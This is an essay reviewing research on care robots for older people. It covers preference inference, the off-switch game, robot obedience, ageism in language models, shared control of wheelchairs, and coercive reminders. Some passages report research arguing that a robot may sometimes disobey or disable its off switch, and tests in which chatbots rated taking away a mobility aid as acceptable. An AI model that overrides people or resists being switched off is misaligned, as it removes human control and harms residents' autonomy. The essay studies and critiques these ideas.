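*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats preference inference as a game between a person and a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from her behaviour. The person knows what she values, while the robot starts with only prior beliefs about it. Each sees the other's moves, and both receive the same score, based on how much she values the outcome. The robot therefore has no goal apart from hers, and it scores better by learning what she values. Her preferences stay fixed throughout the game.

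Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current situation and its current estimate of the person's preferences, which makes the game far easier to solve than most games with hidden information. They also prove that the person should sometimes act differently than she would alone, because doing so may teach the robot more.

In one example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 would make two staples if she were working alone. A robot that expects people to act as if alone would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because she gives up only 0.02 on her own turn and the robot then makes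 50 of each.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar case in a simulated kitchen. The person waits because picking up an ingredient would probably mislead the robot about the recipe. According to the paper, such methods are still far from handling the real world.

In both examples the person has to understand how the robot learns and adapt her behaviour to it. This is hard for anyone, and harder for a woman with dementia. If she stands still, she has probably lost track of what she was doing or needs to catch her breath, but a robot built to expect teaching could treat the pause as a signal about the recipe.

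### When a robot accepts being stopped

Researchers can use the same game to work out when a robot should let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Suppose the robot at the garden door plans to steer the woman back to her chair. It estimates a 0.7 chance that this is good for her, scored as 10, and a 0.3 chance that it is bad for her, scored as −10. Acting at once has an expected score of 7 − 3 = 4, and switching off scores 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good for her, so waiting has the highest expected score, 0.7 × 10 = 7.

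Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that whenever the person is perfectly rational, a robot that waits for her decision never does worse than it would under the alternatives, and it does strictly better if it has any doubt about whether its plan would help or harm her. Their proof is an influential argument for deference, which means that a robot follows a person's instruction even when its own calculation favours something else.

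The robot has less reason to wait if the resident can be wrong. If she judges correctly with probability k, waiting scores 7k − 3(1 − k), or 10k − 3. At 90 percent this is 6, more than the 4 the robot gets by acting, so it still waits. At 60 percent it is only 3, so the robot steers her back without giving her a chance to object. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10, waiting scores 10k, which is below 10 if she makes any mistakes, so it defers only if her judgment is perfect.

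For a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting as

σ² × (how strongly her decisions track the plan's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot).

More doubt (a larger σ²) favours waiting, and more confidence (a mean further from zero) favours acting alone. Designers can't just increase the doubt, because a robot that is very unsure what people want is not much use to them. The paper divides by β instead of multiplying, so a high β there means an unreliable person.

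The paper gives a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone who should not have the switch. It adds that the same argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. It does not discuss the many older people who fall between these cases, whose judgement is sound on some matters or on some days but not others.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and criticises the bell curve and the noisy-choice formula as typically unrealistic. A more important limitation at the garden door is that the robot in the original game can learn about the person's preferences only from whether she stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might do better to disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.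 A care robot has many such sources, including a gait camera, a care record and possibly a worried daughter.

### Whether robots should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does whatever suits those preferences best. The paper assumes that she knows her preferences, that they never change and that she sometimes gives a poor order.

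A robot that acts on its own estimate of what a resident wants does at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided its model of her is correct. The best possible robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best ones anyway. It learns more slowly from a less rational person but eventually gains more by disobeying her. In care, the residents with the poorest judgement would therefore benefit most from a disobedient robot, which is a familiar argument for paternalism.

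I would not accept that conclusion without looking at what the model counts as a benefit.

In the model, value depends on the situation, the robot's action and the person's preferences, but not on who made the decision. Overruling her does not in itself reduce the value, as if the weight w in the garden rule were zero. The model also treats her order only as evidence of what she wants. But when a competent woman tells a carer to let her pass, she has made a decision, and the carer has to respect it even if he doubts she will enjoy the garden.

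Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose list of things the person might care about was too long or too short. Irrelevant extra items made the robot more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. Missing items made it less obedient, and it could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. Suppose the robot at the garden door has a list that covers falls, warmth and comfort but omits her wish to be alone. No combination of those three makes a solitary walk on a wet day the best choice, so the robot will treat her request as a mistake every time.

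An error in β changes what the theoretically best robot does, as it did with "let me pass". It makes no difference to a simpler robot that ignores its prior and picks the preferences that best explain her orders. At 60 percent, she is still more likely to say "let me pass" if she wants to go (0.6) than if she doesn't (0.4), so this robot moves aside. It also follows her first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one.

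Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether it would also have obeyed them by following its model of the resident's preferences. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. This trial is easy to run with requests about lunch or television, but harder with requests to walk on wet paving. Overall, they advise that robots err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

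### What goes wrong in old age

A robot can misjudge what a resident wants because it mishears her. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. Two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper made significantly more errors with the 25 people with dementia than with those without impairment. The gap was especially large for smart-home commands, such as turning on a light, and smaller with the larger version of Whisper. There was no significant gap for people with mild cognitive impairment.

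The participants read fixed sentences aloud, and Cohn and colleagues left out four people with severe impairment, so everyday speech in a care home may well be harder to recognise. They also point out that voice assistants often wait only a set time for an answer, and so interrupt people who speak slowly.

Such errors make a woman's words less reliable even if her mind is clear. Suppose her words match her wishes 90 percent of the time, but the recogniser reverses their meaning one time in four. The robot then receives the right message only 70 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and hearing "let me pass" raises its estimate of the chance that she wants to pass from 0.3 to 0.5. Real errors more often produce nonsense than a clean reversal, but they also make her request weaker evidence of what she wants.

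A resident's movements can also mislead the robot. Jeon and colleagues treat a push on the robot's arm as a correction, but a resident may grab the arm to keep her balance, or her hand may shake. If the robot takes these movements for corrections, it learns preferences that she doesn't have.

Someone with dementia may also be lucid at breakfast and confused by evening, but a single β applies to everything she says, whatever the time or subject. Ghosal and colleagues recommend separate values for different kinds of feedback, and designers could extend this to different decisions and times of day. That would require far more data about each resident, and asking a resident what she wants is often simpler than inferring it.

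People's wishes also change, particularly after a move into a care home, but the cooperative game and the obedience study both assume that they stay fixed. A woman who turned down trips to the garden every day in her first month may come to like them. A robot that treats her preferences as fixed will still take those refusals as evidence that she doesn't want to go, even when she asks to.

### What language models assume about older people

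For a new resident with no history to learn from, a designer might use a language model to set the prior of 0.3. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that used language models to predict which robot actions people would find acceptable.

They then tested how such models respond to descriptions of people. In one task, a factory robot rated how far it could trust a person, on the premise that it could use the rating to decide how much weight to give that person's commands. GPT-3.5 gave low trust ratings to people described as blind, mute or paralysed, although none of these conditions impairs judgement. In a care home, such a model could lower a woman's trust rating from 90 percent to 60 percent because she cannot walk. Another model, Mistral 7B, selected sadness as the expression a robot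 should show to an "old" or "elderly" person, but GPT-3.5 did not.

Azeem and colleagues also asked four chatbots from December 2023 to rate a list of harmful robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. The only task that all four rated acceptable was taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission, and it was the only one that Microsoft's Copilot rated acceptable. A possible explanation is that moving a walker into a corner looks like tidying up, even though it leaves its owner unable to get out of her chair. The researchers ran each prompt once and used no physical robot, and newer models have since replaced these four, so the result is mainly a warning about what to test.

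More recent tests look at attitudes to age directly. Psychologists distinguish hostile ageism, such as resenting older people as a burden, from benevolent ageism, which is warm towards them but assumes they are less capable and need help. Zhang, Ren and Song (2024), in *AGE-RELATED VALUE ORIENTATIONS IN LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS (LLMS)*, found that six older models showed less hostile ageism than human participants but about as much benevolent ageism. Cheng and Vinge (2025), in *Geriatric Attitude of ChatGPT4.o and Its Evaluation by Social Workers*, report that GPT-4o scored higher than medical trainees and doctors on positive attitudes to older people. This is only partly reassuring, because one of the statements behind the score was that most old people are pleasant to be with, and a carer can believe that and still make all of an older person's decisions for them.

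For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and an older Llama model write 594 short stories about everyday matters such as banking and making friends. When the prompt gave no age, the main character's median age was 30, and 15 of 198 main characters were 60 or over. Older characters received help from someone younger in about 55 percent of their stories and from someone their own age in 8 percent. They solved the central problem themselves in 46 percent of their stories, compared with 57 percent for young characters, but this difference was not statistically significant.

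In a few of the models' stories, help turned into control. A daughter decides to renovate her father's home for his safety, and a refrigerator announces, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection". Fiction is weak evidence of how a model would run a real refrigerator, and a story can include such a machine to criticise it. Still, the models are current or recent, and a care robot built on one could start with the same assumptions about who needs protecting.

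Designers might also ask a model to play an 84-year-old and answer on residents' behalf, but the robot's initial assumptions about what a resident wants could then come from a stereotype. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) analysed 61,200 responses from models that process images and text and found behaviour consistent with stereotypes of older adults. It warns against uncritically using models as stand-ins for a group.

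There is also a case for taking age into account. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a cognitively impaired man of 76 who died in 2025 after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone. It also notes that instructions for repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark could lead to a fall if the person asking is old and has limited mobility. The researchers tested ten models on 500 risky prompts, which a language model had generated from researcher-written examples. The share of safe replies ranged from 22.6 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 89.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many models gave unsafe replies to prompts they could recognise as unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, flagged 95.2 percent of the prompts as unsafe when asked directly, but gave safe replies to only 45 percent.

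Fan and colleagues want to protect older adults "without assuming incapacity". They recommend treating age as one cue among several, and they acknowledge that too many refusals can reduce users' autonomy. Their scoring conflicts with these aims because a reply counts as safe only if it both avoids enabling the harm and explicitly acknowledges an age-related vulnerability. For GPT-5.1, 43.8 percent of replies counted as unsafe, and 30.2 percent of all replies failed just one of these requirements. The published totals do not separate replies that gave dangerous advice from those that only left out age. A retired electrician who mentions that he is 80 and asks how to fix his ceiling light could get excellent advice about ladders and fuses, but the reply would still count as unsafe if it didn't bring up his age.

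## Shared control of wheelchairs, walkers and feeding arms

A resident steers a powered wheelchair with a joystick, and a computer in the chair can change the movement as she drives. Engineers call this shared control, because her commands and the computer's together determine how the chair moves. It lets people drive who would otherwise crash. It can also partly override a resident without refusing her command outright, by moving the chair more slowly or further left than she intended.

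### Blending two commands

In the simplest kind of shared control, the robot predicts where the person is heading, computes the command it would give to get there safely, and mixes the two:

u = (1 − α)u_person + αu_robot.

Here u is the command that reaches the motors and α is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose a resident pushes forward at 0.5 m/s, the robot commands a stop because a laundry cart is ahead, and α is 0.8. The chair moves at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1 m/s, so in ten seconds she covers one metre instead of five. She can't make up the difference by pushing harder, because she would have to command 2.5 m/s, a jogging pace.

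Averaging can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If she steers left around a pillar at 0.3 m/s and the robot would steer right at the same speed, then at α = 0.5 the sideways movements cancel and the chair drives straight at the pillar. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheelchair that should avoid this problem because it blends paths instead of motor commands. Its software blends the path implied by the joystick with its own planned route, then looks for movements that follow the blended path without hitting anything.

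The split of control depends on how designers set α. In the CoNav Chair, the driver's share grows with the number of joystick signals, k, that she gives in a short period. The published formula for her share, 1 − e^k, would make it negative. With 1 − e^(−k), which is presumably what the researchers meant, one signal gives her 63 percent of the control and three give her 95 percent. A driver who keeps signalling therefore gains control quickly, but so might a driver with a tremor, if the chair counts each shake as a signal.

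Other designers base the user's share of control on how well they drive. Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, describe a chair that weighs the user's commands against its own by how safe, smooth and direct the driving has been. In a trial with 30 hospital patients, most of the differences in performance between good and bad drivers disappeared. But a resident who takes a longer route to look at the fish tank scores badly on directness, so the chair could reduce her control.

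Users can also choose for themselves how a robot shares control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people adjust how a robotic arm shared control with them. All of them, four with spinal cord injuries and 13 without injuries, arrived at a setting. It is unclear whether a resident with dementia could do the same.

### When the robot predicts the wrong goal

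Suppose a corridor leads to the dining room on the left and the garden door on the right. Because it is noon, the robot starts with a 0.8 probability that the resident is going to lunch and 0.2 that she is going to the garden. Driving straight ahead fits both goals equally well, so it doesn't change the estimate. Then she steers right. If people going to the garden do this 70 percent of the time at that point, and people going to lunch do it 20 percent of the time, the probability that she wants the garden rises from 0.2 to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.16) = 0.47. The dining room is still more likely, so the robot steers left. This is the same calculation as with "let me pass", applied to joystick movement.

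She is now steering right at 0.3 m/s and the robot is steering left at 0.3 m/s. With α at 0.6, the chair's speed to the right is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.06 m/s, so it drifts left although she is steering right. To move right at 0.3 m/s, she would have to command 1.2 m/s, four times her original command.

If she does push that hard, the robot will probably revise its prediction and steer right as well. For a moment she keeps pushing as hard as she did when it was steering against her, and the chair swings right at 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.66 m/s, more than twice as fast as she intended. Anyone watching would think she was a bad driver, and a chair that shares control according to how smoothly she drives would give her less of it.

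People have experienced milder versions of this. Two residents in Viswanathan and colleagues' study noticed jerks when their steering differed strongly from the chair's. Drivers of the CoNav Chair described a delay that led them to push harder, after which "it would suddenly jerk too much". The delay came mainly from the hardware rather than a wrong prediction, but it led to over-correction in the same way.

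*Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) summarises a trial of CARMEN, a wheelchair that can share the steering with its driver. The trial included 18 people with physical or cognitive disabilities, most of them older adults. All of them could finish a household course when the chair shared the steering, but some could not when it only prevented collisions. Shared steering was also usually more efficient, except for drivers with high cognitive ability, who may have resisted the chair's assistance.

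A motorised walker could blend commands in the same way, using the push on its handles instead of a joystick. Wrong predictions would be more dangerous because the user is standing and leaning on the machine, so a swing that would annoy someone in a wheelchair could make a walker user fall. The wheelchair and arm experiments below are a poor guide to walkers because they tested people who were sitting down.

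### Stopping, steering around and driving automatically

Many shared-control wheelchairs leave the driver alone until she comes close to an obstacle, then take over some or all of the movement.

| Scheme | What the driver controls | What happens as she nears an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | A share of speed and direction | The chair gradually slows or bends away |
| Stopping | Everything, until she is close | The chair stops, and she has to find a way round |
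| Steering around | Everything, until she is close | The chair turns away but keeps its speed |
| Automatic driving | Only whether to stop | The chair follows its own route past it |

How and colleagues tested a wheelchair that detects obstacles with a camera and blocks movement towards them. After about two seconds, a voice suggests a direction, such as "try turning left". Five care-home residents with cognitive impairment enrolled, and two, aged 62 and 69, finished. These two each drove an obstacle course five times with the system and five times without it.

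Both drivers had fewer collisions when using the system and found driving less demanding. The 69-year-old made 10 percent of right turns without a collision when driving unaided and all of them with the system. Neither driver finished the course faster with it, and the 62-year-old took longer at first. One driver followed the spoken advice 76 percent of the time and the other 56 percent. With only two people, day-to-day variation could explain some of these results, though probably not the improvement in right turns.

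Viswanathan and colleagues compared stopping, steering around obstacles and automatic driving. Their ten participants lived in three care homes in British Columbia, were 62 to 98 years old and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Half had previously been unable to get permission to use a powered wheelchair. A researcher with a second joystick stood in for the chair's software. The team told the residents this before each session, but several talked as though the chair were acting on its own.

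Each resident did five driving tasks three times in each of three modes, for a total of 45 trials. The tasks were using a lift, pulling up to a table, backing into a parking space, driving down a corridor and getting through an obstacle course. After each task the residents ranked the modes, which gave 50 rankings for each pair of modes.

In 50 rankings, the ten participants preferred steering around to stopping 28 times and the reverse 9 times. They preferred steering around to automatic driving 26 times and the reverse 17 times. In the remaining rankings they had no clear preference. Both differences were statistically significant, although 50 rankings from ten people are weaker evidence than rankings from 50 people. They preferred automatic driving to stopping 26 times and the reverse 18 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

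Stopping leaves the steering entirely to residents, yet it did worse than steering around, which suggests that they didn't simply want as much control as possible. One man said stopping was "not really doing much to help", since he had to find the free space by trial and error. Steering around let residents keep moving, and some of them may not have noticed every correction.

Participants cared a good deal about where the chair went. One woman wanted it to go where she chose "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. A man became frustrated when the spoken directions contradicted him, and said he sometimes liked to go his own way. The experiment probably understates such conflicts, because the researchers set every destination in advance and the operator never had to guess where the person wanted to go, as a chair in a care home often would.

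### Feeding arms

A person who eats with a robotic arm steers little but makes many small decisions. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), an arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In the version with the least robot autonomy, the person chose how the fork went into the fruit, the angle at which the food approached the mouth, and when it approached. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. The team also staged errors, such as a failed attempt to pick up the food.

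The ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. Participants found that making every decision took more effort than the fully automatic feeding they had tried earlier, but automating one decision out of three did not noticeably reduce the effort. They said they would accept errors about 30 percent of the time when the arm picked up food and about 25 percent of the time when it brought food to the mouth. Eight more people with impairments, aged 25 to 77, watched videos of an actor using the arm, and their ratings did not differ significantly either.

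The six participants with the greatest limitations rated the arm as more useful than the other four did. One of them, who had quadriplegia, wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed. Another participant owned an arm with no automation and said that eating one piece of fruit with it took about 45 minutes. A trial in the experiment took a minute and a half on average. Manual control that slow is unlikely to feel like freedom, even if it lets the person choose the angle of the fork.

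Feeding arms also predict users' goals. When the timing was automatic, the robot brought the food closer once its camera detected an open mouth, a cue the researchers had learned from caregivers. At dinner with friends, an open mouth may not mean that the person wants a bite, because people also open their mouths to talk.

### Sense of agency as a measure

Researchers often study how shared control affects people by measuring their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. Some ask people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which tends to feel shorter when they believe they caused the effect. Others use questionnaires. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) chose one for *Preserving Sense of Agency*, noting doubts about whether indirect methods such as time estimates predict anything that matters to users.

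Yang and colleagues recruited 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university. The respondents read descriptions of four household robots, without using any of them, and rated how much control, free will and responsibility they would have with each. Yang and colleagues used the answers to build a statistical model that predicts the following scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
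|---|---|
| The user drives it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer has programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator drives it by remote control | 1.4 |

A robot that acts alone scored a full point higher when the user had taught it. For someone who trusted the hired operator, the model raises the last score to 2.6. These respondents cared more about who decides what the robot does than about whether it moves by itself. In a care home, the manufacturer and the staff would usually decide, as in the lower half of the table.

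The respondents' preferences depended on risk. They mostly favoured the two robots that act alone when the task was watering plants or fetching the mail, but they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves to prepare a snack for a child with allergies or fetch their own medicines after surgery. Some ranked that option lower because they doubted they could drive the robot well, a doubt that a resident with shaky hands would have more reason to hold than a student.

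A resident's sense of agency, or her feeling of being in control, can be wrong. If a wheelchair corrects her steering so smoothly that she doesn't notice, she may report full control over a route she did not choose. A high score for sense of agency suggests that her experience is good, but it can't show that the chair goes where she wants.

### Whether people prefer control to performance

Engineers often cite the finding that people would rather control a machine themselves even when it works better automatically. The clearest example is a trial at the University of Central Florida (UCF). *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a small pilot study. Ten people with spinal cord injuries took part, according to the web page of the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF. For three weeks they used a wheelchair-mounted arm to pick up objects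 and put them down, either steering it by hand or supervising it while it worked automatically.

Wired's *Quadriplegics Prefer Robot Arms on Manual, not Automatic* (2010) reports that the automatic arm easily outperformed the manual one on every quantitative measure, but users liked it less. Aman Behal, one of the researchers, thought the automatic arm was too easy to use. He compared it to having to watch a robot vacuum cleaner, which soon becomes frustrating or boring.

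This result is surprising, but the evidence for it is weak. The trial split ten people into two very small cohorts, so participants apparently used one mode each and never compared them. Boredom also fits Behal's explanation at least as well as a wish for control does. People might well have liked an automatic arm that they didn't need to watch.

The CoNav Chair trial is weaker evidence for the claim, although its result looks more decisive. Xu and colleagues asked 21 healthy adults aged 18 to 45 to drive down a narrow corridor lined with whiteboards and inflatable dummies. Fifteen liked shared control best, six preferred to drive manually, and nobody chose automatic driving. But the chair collided with things 158 times in total under automatic driving, compared with 27 times under manual driving and 18 under shared control. These collisions could explain why nobody chose automatic driving,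 even if the participants didn't care about being in control.

In this trial, average times were 73 seconds with shared control and 92 with manual driving, and people used the joystick much less with shared control. Automatic driving took about as long as shared control. However, the difference in collisions between shared and manual driving was not significant, and everyone drove in shared mode last, when they had had the most practice.

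| Experiment | Participants | Did automation perform better? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Disabled, recruited for spinal cord injury and not for age | Yes |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Older, with cognitive impairment and difficulty getting around | It drove almost perfectly, with a human operator |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Disabled, mostly under 60 | The team staged both successes and errors |
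| Xu and colleagues | Neither old nor disabled | No, it had by far the most collisions |
| Yang and colleagues | Young adults, with no disabilities reported | Nobody used a robot |

The wheelchair study in British Columbia is therefore the best test with older people. The automatic chair hardly ever made a mistake, but the residents still preferred steering by 26 rankings to 17. All ten said at some point that they would rather drive than be driven. Viswanathan and colleagues also cite two studies in which people without cognitive impairment accepted a system more readily, or found it less frustrating, when they had more control, even though automation performed better. The claim holds up as a tendency, but a large minority of the rankings, 17 out of 50, favored the automatic chair.

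Users can also prefer assistance that worsens their performance. How and colleagues describe tests of an earlier wheelchair system, Hephaestus, in which four disabled drivers preferred steering assistance to none, even though it made them slower and did not prevent every collision.

Fear of an automatic wheelchair may depend on whether someone is beside the rider, and not only on who controls the chair. *Discussion of Intelligent Electric Wheelchairs for Caregivers and Care Recipients* (Hashizume, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) describes rides given to two residents of a Japanese nursing home, aged 92 and 93. An experimenter pushed the chair, then steered it from beside them, then drove it from a distance. The 93-year-old man was afraid during the last ride because the chair was not under his control. But he had not controlled it on the earlier rides either, and they had not frightened him.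 Only on the last ride was nobody next to him. He thought the fear might fade as the chair improved.

Several of the Canadian residents wanted more automation for particular jobs. In the corridor, five residents preferred automatic driving and two preferred steering around. One woman would have used automatic driving when she was tired or sore, another to get up the slope to see a friend, and a third "all the time, all day long". The same residents were nervous of it at the table, where some shouted "stop!" or reached for the edge to tap it as the chair slid their knees underneath. One woman often fell asleep during automatic driving and worried that she would forget how to drive. *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation* likewise warns that relying too much on automatic driving does not help people keep their remaining physical abilities.

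A man with Parkinson's disease wanted the wheelchair to take him to the dining room when his symptoms made movement difficult, but wanted to drive there himself at other times. He also wanted to be able to change the destination on the way, which an automatic chair could allow without requiring him to steer.

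## Reminders, persuasion and refusal

A care robot can restrict a resident's choices without touching her or her wheelchair. It can remind her until she gives in, make one of her options sound foolish, provide one service only if she accepts another, or refuse her requests. Much of this takes only a loudspeaker and a timer, so even a simple tabletop robot can do it.

### Where informing ends and pressure begins

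Mental health workers have long had to ask when encouraging a patient becomes coercion. *Voluntary in quotation marks*, an interview study with people who use mental health services, summarises Szmukler and Appelbaum's ranking of "treatment pressures". The ranking runs from persuasion, meaning rational argument, through interpersonal leverage and inducements to threats. The table applies it to what a robot might say about a glass of water. The robot's lines are invented, and the first row, for plain information, is an addition to the ranking.

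| Step | What it involves | What a robot might say |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Stating a fact | "You last had a drink at nine." |
| Persuasion | Giving reasons | "Drinking more may help with your headaches." |
| Interpersonal leverage | Making warmth depend on the answer | "I'm so disappointed when you don't drink." |
| Inducement | Offering something extra | "Drink this and I'll play your records." |
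| Threat | Leaving her worse off if she refuses | "No records until you've had your water." |

The same words can make an offer or a threat. "Drink this and I'll play your records" is an offer to a resident who has no other music, but if the robot has played her records every evening for a year, it is threatening to take them away. The difference depends on what she would have had without being asked for anything, and that baseline shifts as she comes to rely on the robot.

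By this test, pressure begins when somebody adds an unpleasant consequence to saying no. Repetition can be such a consequence. A second reminder informs a woman who has forgotten the first, but if she heard the first and said no, the second gives her no new information and can only work by wearing her down. If a resident has memory loss, the robot may be unable to tell these cases apart, because she may have forgotten both the reminder and her refusal. When the Andersons' robot warns a patient that it will notify an overseer, it is arguably already making a threat.

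*Persuasion or coercion?* found that mental health professionals disagree about what informal coercion is. According to the systematic review *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*, professionals often use it unintentionally, and patients may feel more or less coerced than they are. Asking residents whether they feel pressured is therefore useful, but it won't reveal every case of coercion.

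### Reminders in practice

Most robots do little to check whether a reminder worked. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* reviews work on robot reminders in care institutions. Of the works it lists, sixteen describe robots that present a reminder at an appropriate time, five describe robots that repeat it when necessary, three describe robots that monitor whether it succeeded, and only one describes a robot that adapts to the situation. A robot that doesn't monitor the outcome can't single out a resident for refusing, but it also can't distinguish her from someone who missed the reminder because they were in the bathroom. If a carer sets it to repeat reminders, it will repeat them to both.

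*A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2025) tested tabletop robots in homes in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands for two to six weeks. The 90 participants were older people and their relatives and professional caregivers. Caregivers used an app to set reminders, including at least three a day about meals, and the robot spoke them aloud. It could not understand speech, so older people had to answer on a tablet. They could also mute the whole system, which added to their sense of control.

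The older participants said that they always acted on the reminders in the end, but they mostly disagreed that the robot influenced them, with average ratings between 1.8 and 3.6 out of 7. One explained that the task "was always already in my head". Such reminders don't restrict people, because they already intend to do the task. Both findings are self-reported, and the study includes little evidence about residents who disagreed with a reminder.

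Some reminders came at the wrong time. One woman's medicine schedule depended on when she finished dinner, which the system couldn't detect. In a survey, *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, older people accepted meal and drink reminders less often than younger people did, although the two groups did not differ significantly on diet advice or monitoring. The paper suggests this is because a reminder can sound like an order.

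### Persuasion and nudges

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and identified 24 persuasive strategies. Some inform people, for example by explaining how a behaviour affects their health. Others rely on social habits. Robots told people that "most people have taken something to drink", presented themselves as the work of physiotherapists, or made a "cheers" gesture to get someone to drink water. One taunted people during exercise by asking, "Can you even make it?"

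*Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) distinguishes messages about the consequences of a behaviour from messages that draw on the relationship between person and robot. If a robot tells a resident that drinking water will help with her headaches, she can check whether it does, or decide that she doesn't mind the headaches. "Your health really matters to me" is much harder to answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers might study this kind of message in robots. Nobody has good reason to believe that it is true of a current care robot, but if the robot provides most of her company, refusing it may still feel like letting down a friend.

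A nudge is milder because it changes how options are presented but leaves all of them open and about equally easy to choose. For example, a robot might nudge a resident towards water by putting it at the near end of a tray and the biscuits at the far end. She can still take a biscuit, unless she can't reach that far, in which case the arrangement amounts to a refusal.

There is little evidence on how such techniques affect older people. Only nine of the 39 studies recruited older adults, and 25 of the 38 conducted in laboratories or field settings consisted of a single session. The review did not assess which strategies work. It warns that repeated health warnings, criticism or comparisons with others could make people feel guilty or patronised, and recommends measuring reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. A resident who drinks when a robot prompts her on the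 first day might be refusing everything by the third week, and a one-session experiment would miss that change.

### Marie's drinks

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, used a story about a woman named Marie to explore whether a robot should make one service depend on the resident's cooperation. Marie is 78 and has lived alone since her husband died. She has leg ulcers, which heal better if she moves around. Several times a day her robot suggests that she walk with it to the window, but she is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable. She also sends it to the kitchen for bottled water, although her nurse has suggested that she go along and let it carry the drinks back.

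Marie is grateful for reminders about her antibiotics, but reminders to raise her leg irritate her because she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. Sometimes she lowers the leg so that her cat can sit on her lap. When the nurse asks whether she is moving more, she says yes, although she isn't.

In the story, the robot fetches the water. The researchers asked focus groups how far the robot should go instead, including whether it should refuse to fetch drinks unless Marie came to the kitchen. They held 21 groups, nine in France and six each in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers (mostly relatives) and 37 professionals. The older participants lived at home and had no cognitive decline.

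If the robot obeys Marie, it respects her personal autonomy, but she may later lose the ability to fetch anything for herself, and with it some of her independence. If it refuses, she may start walking, or she may stay in her chair and become dehydrated.

Most of the older people thought the user should stay in control. "If they say 'no' it should be 'no', shouldn't it?" said one in France. Several added that a robot shouldn't override a decision just because other people disapproved of it, and pointed out that adults are free to smoke and drink too much. But one participant who had spent four months in a chair wanted the robot to push harder, because getting up hurts and "you need a lot of persuasion". Another objected that the robot wouldn't know whether Marie's leg was worse that day, or whether she had a hangover.

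The relatives agreed that older people should decide, except those with cognitive impairment. They doubted that a robot would change anyone's habits, and one predicted that her father would say "Switch that device off." Most opposed letting it refuse Marie drinks, since she might be unable to get up.

The professionals also wanted residents in control, though some would let the robot go against a resident's wishes when her safety was at risk. They knew clients who had stopped doing things for themselves because a carer was there to do them, and they expected the same to happen with a robot. Even so, they thought forcing people would backfire. One proposed a bargain in which the resident watches television until six and then takes a five-minute walk.

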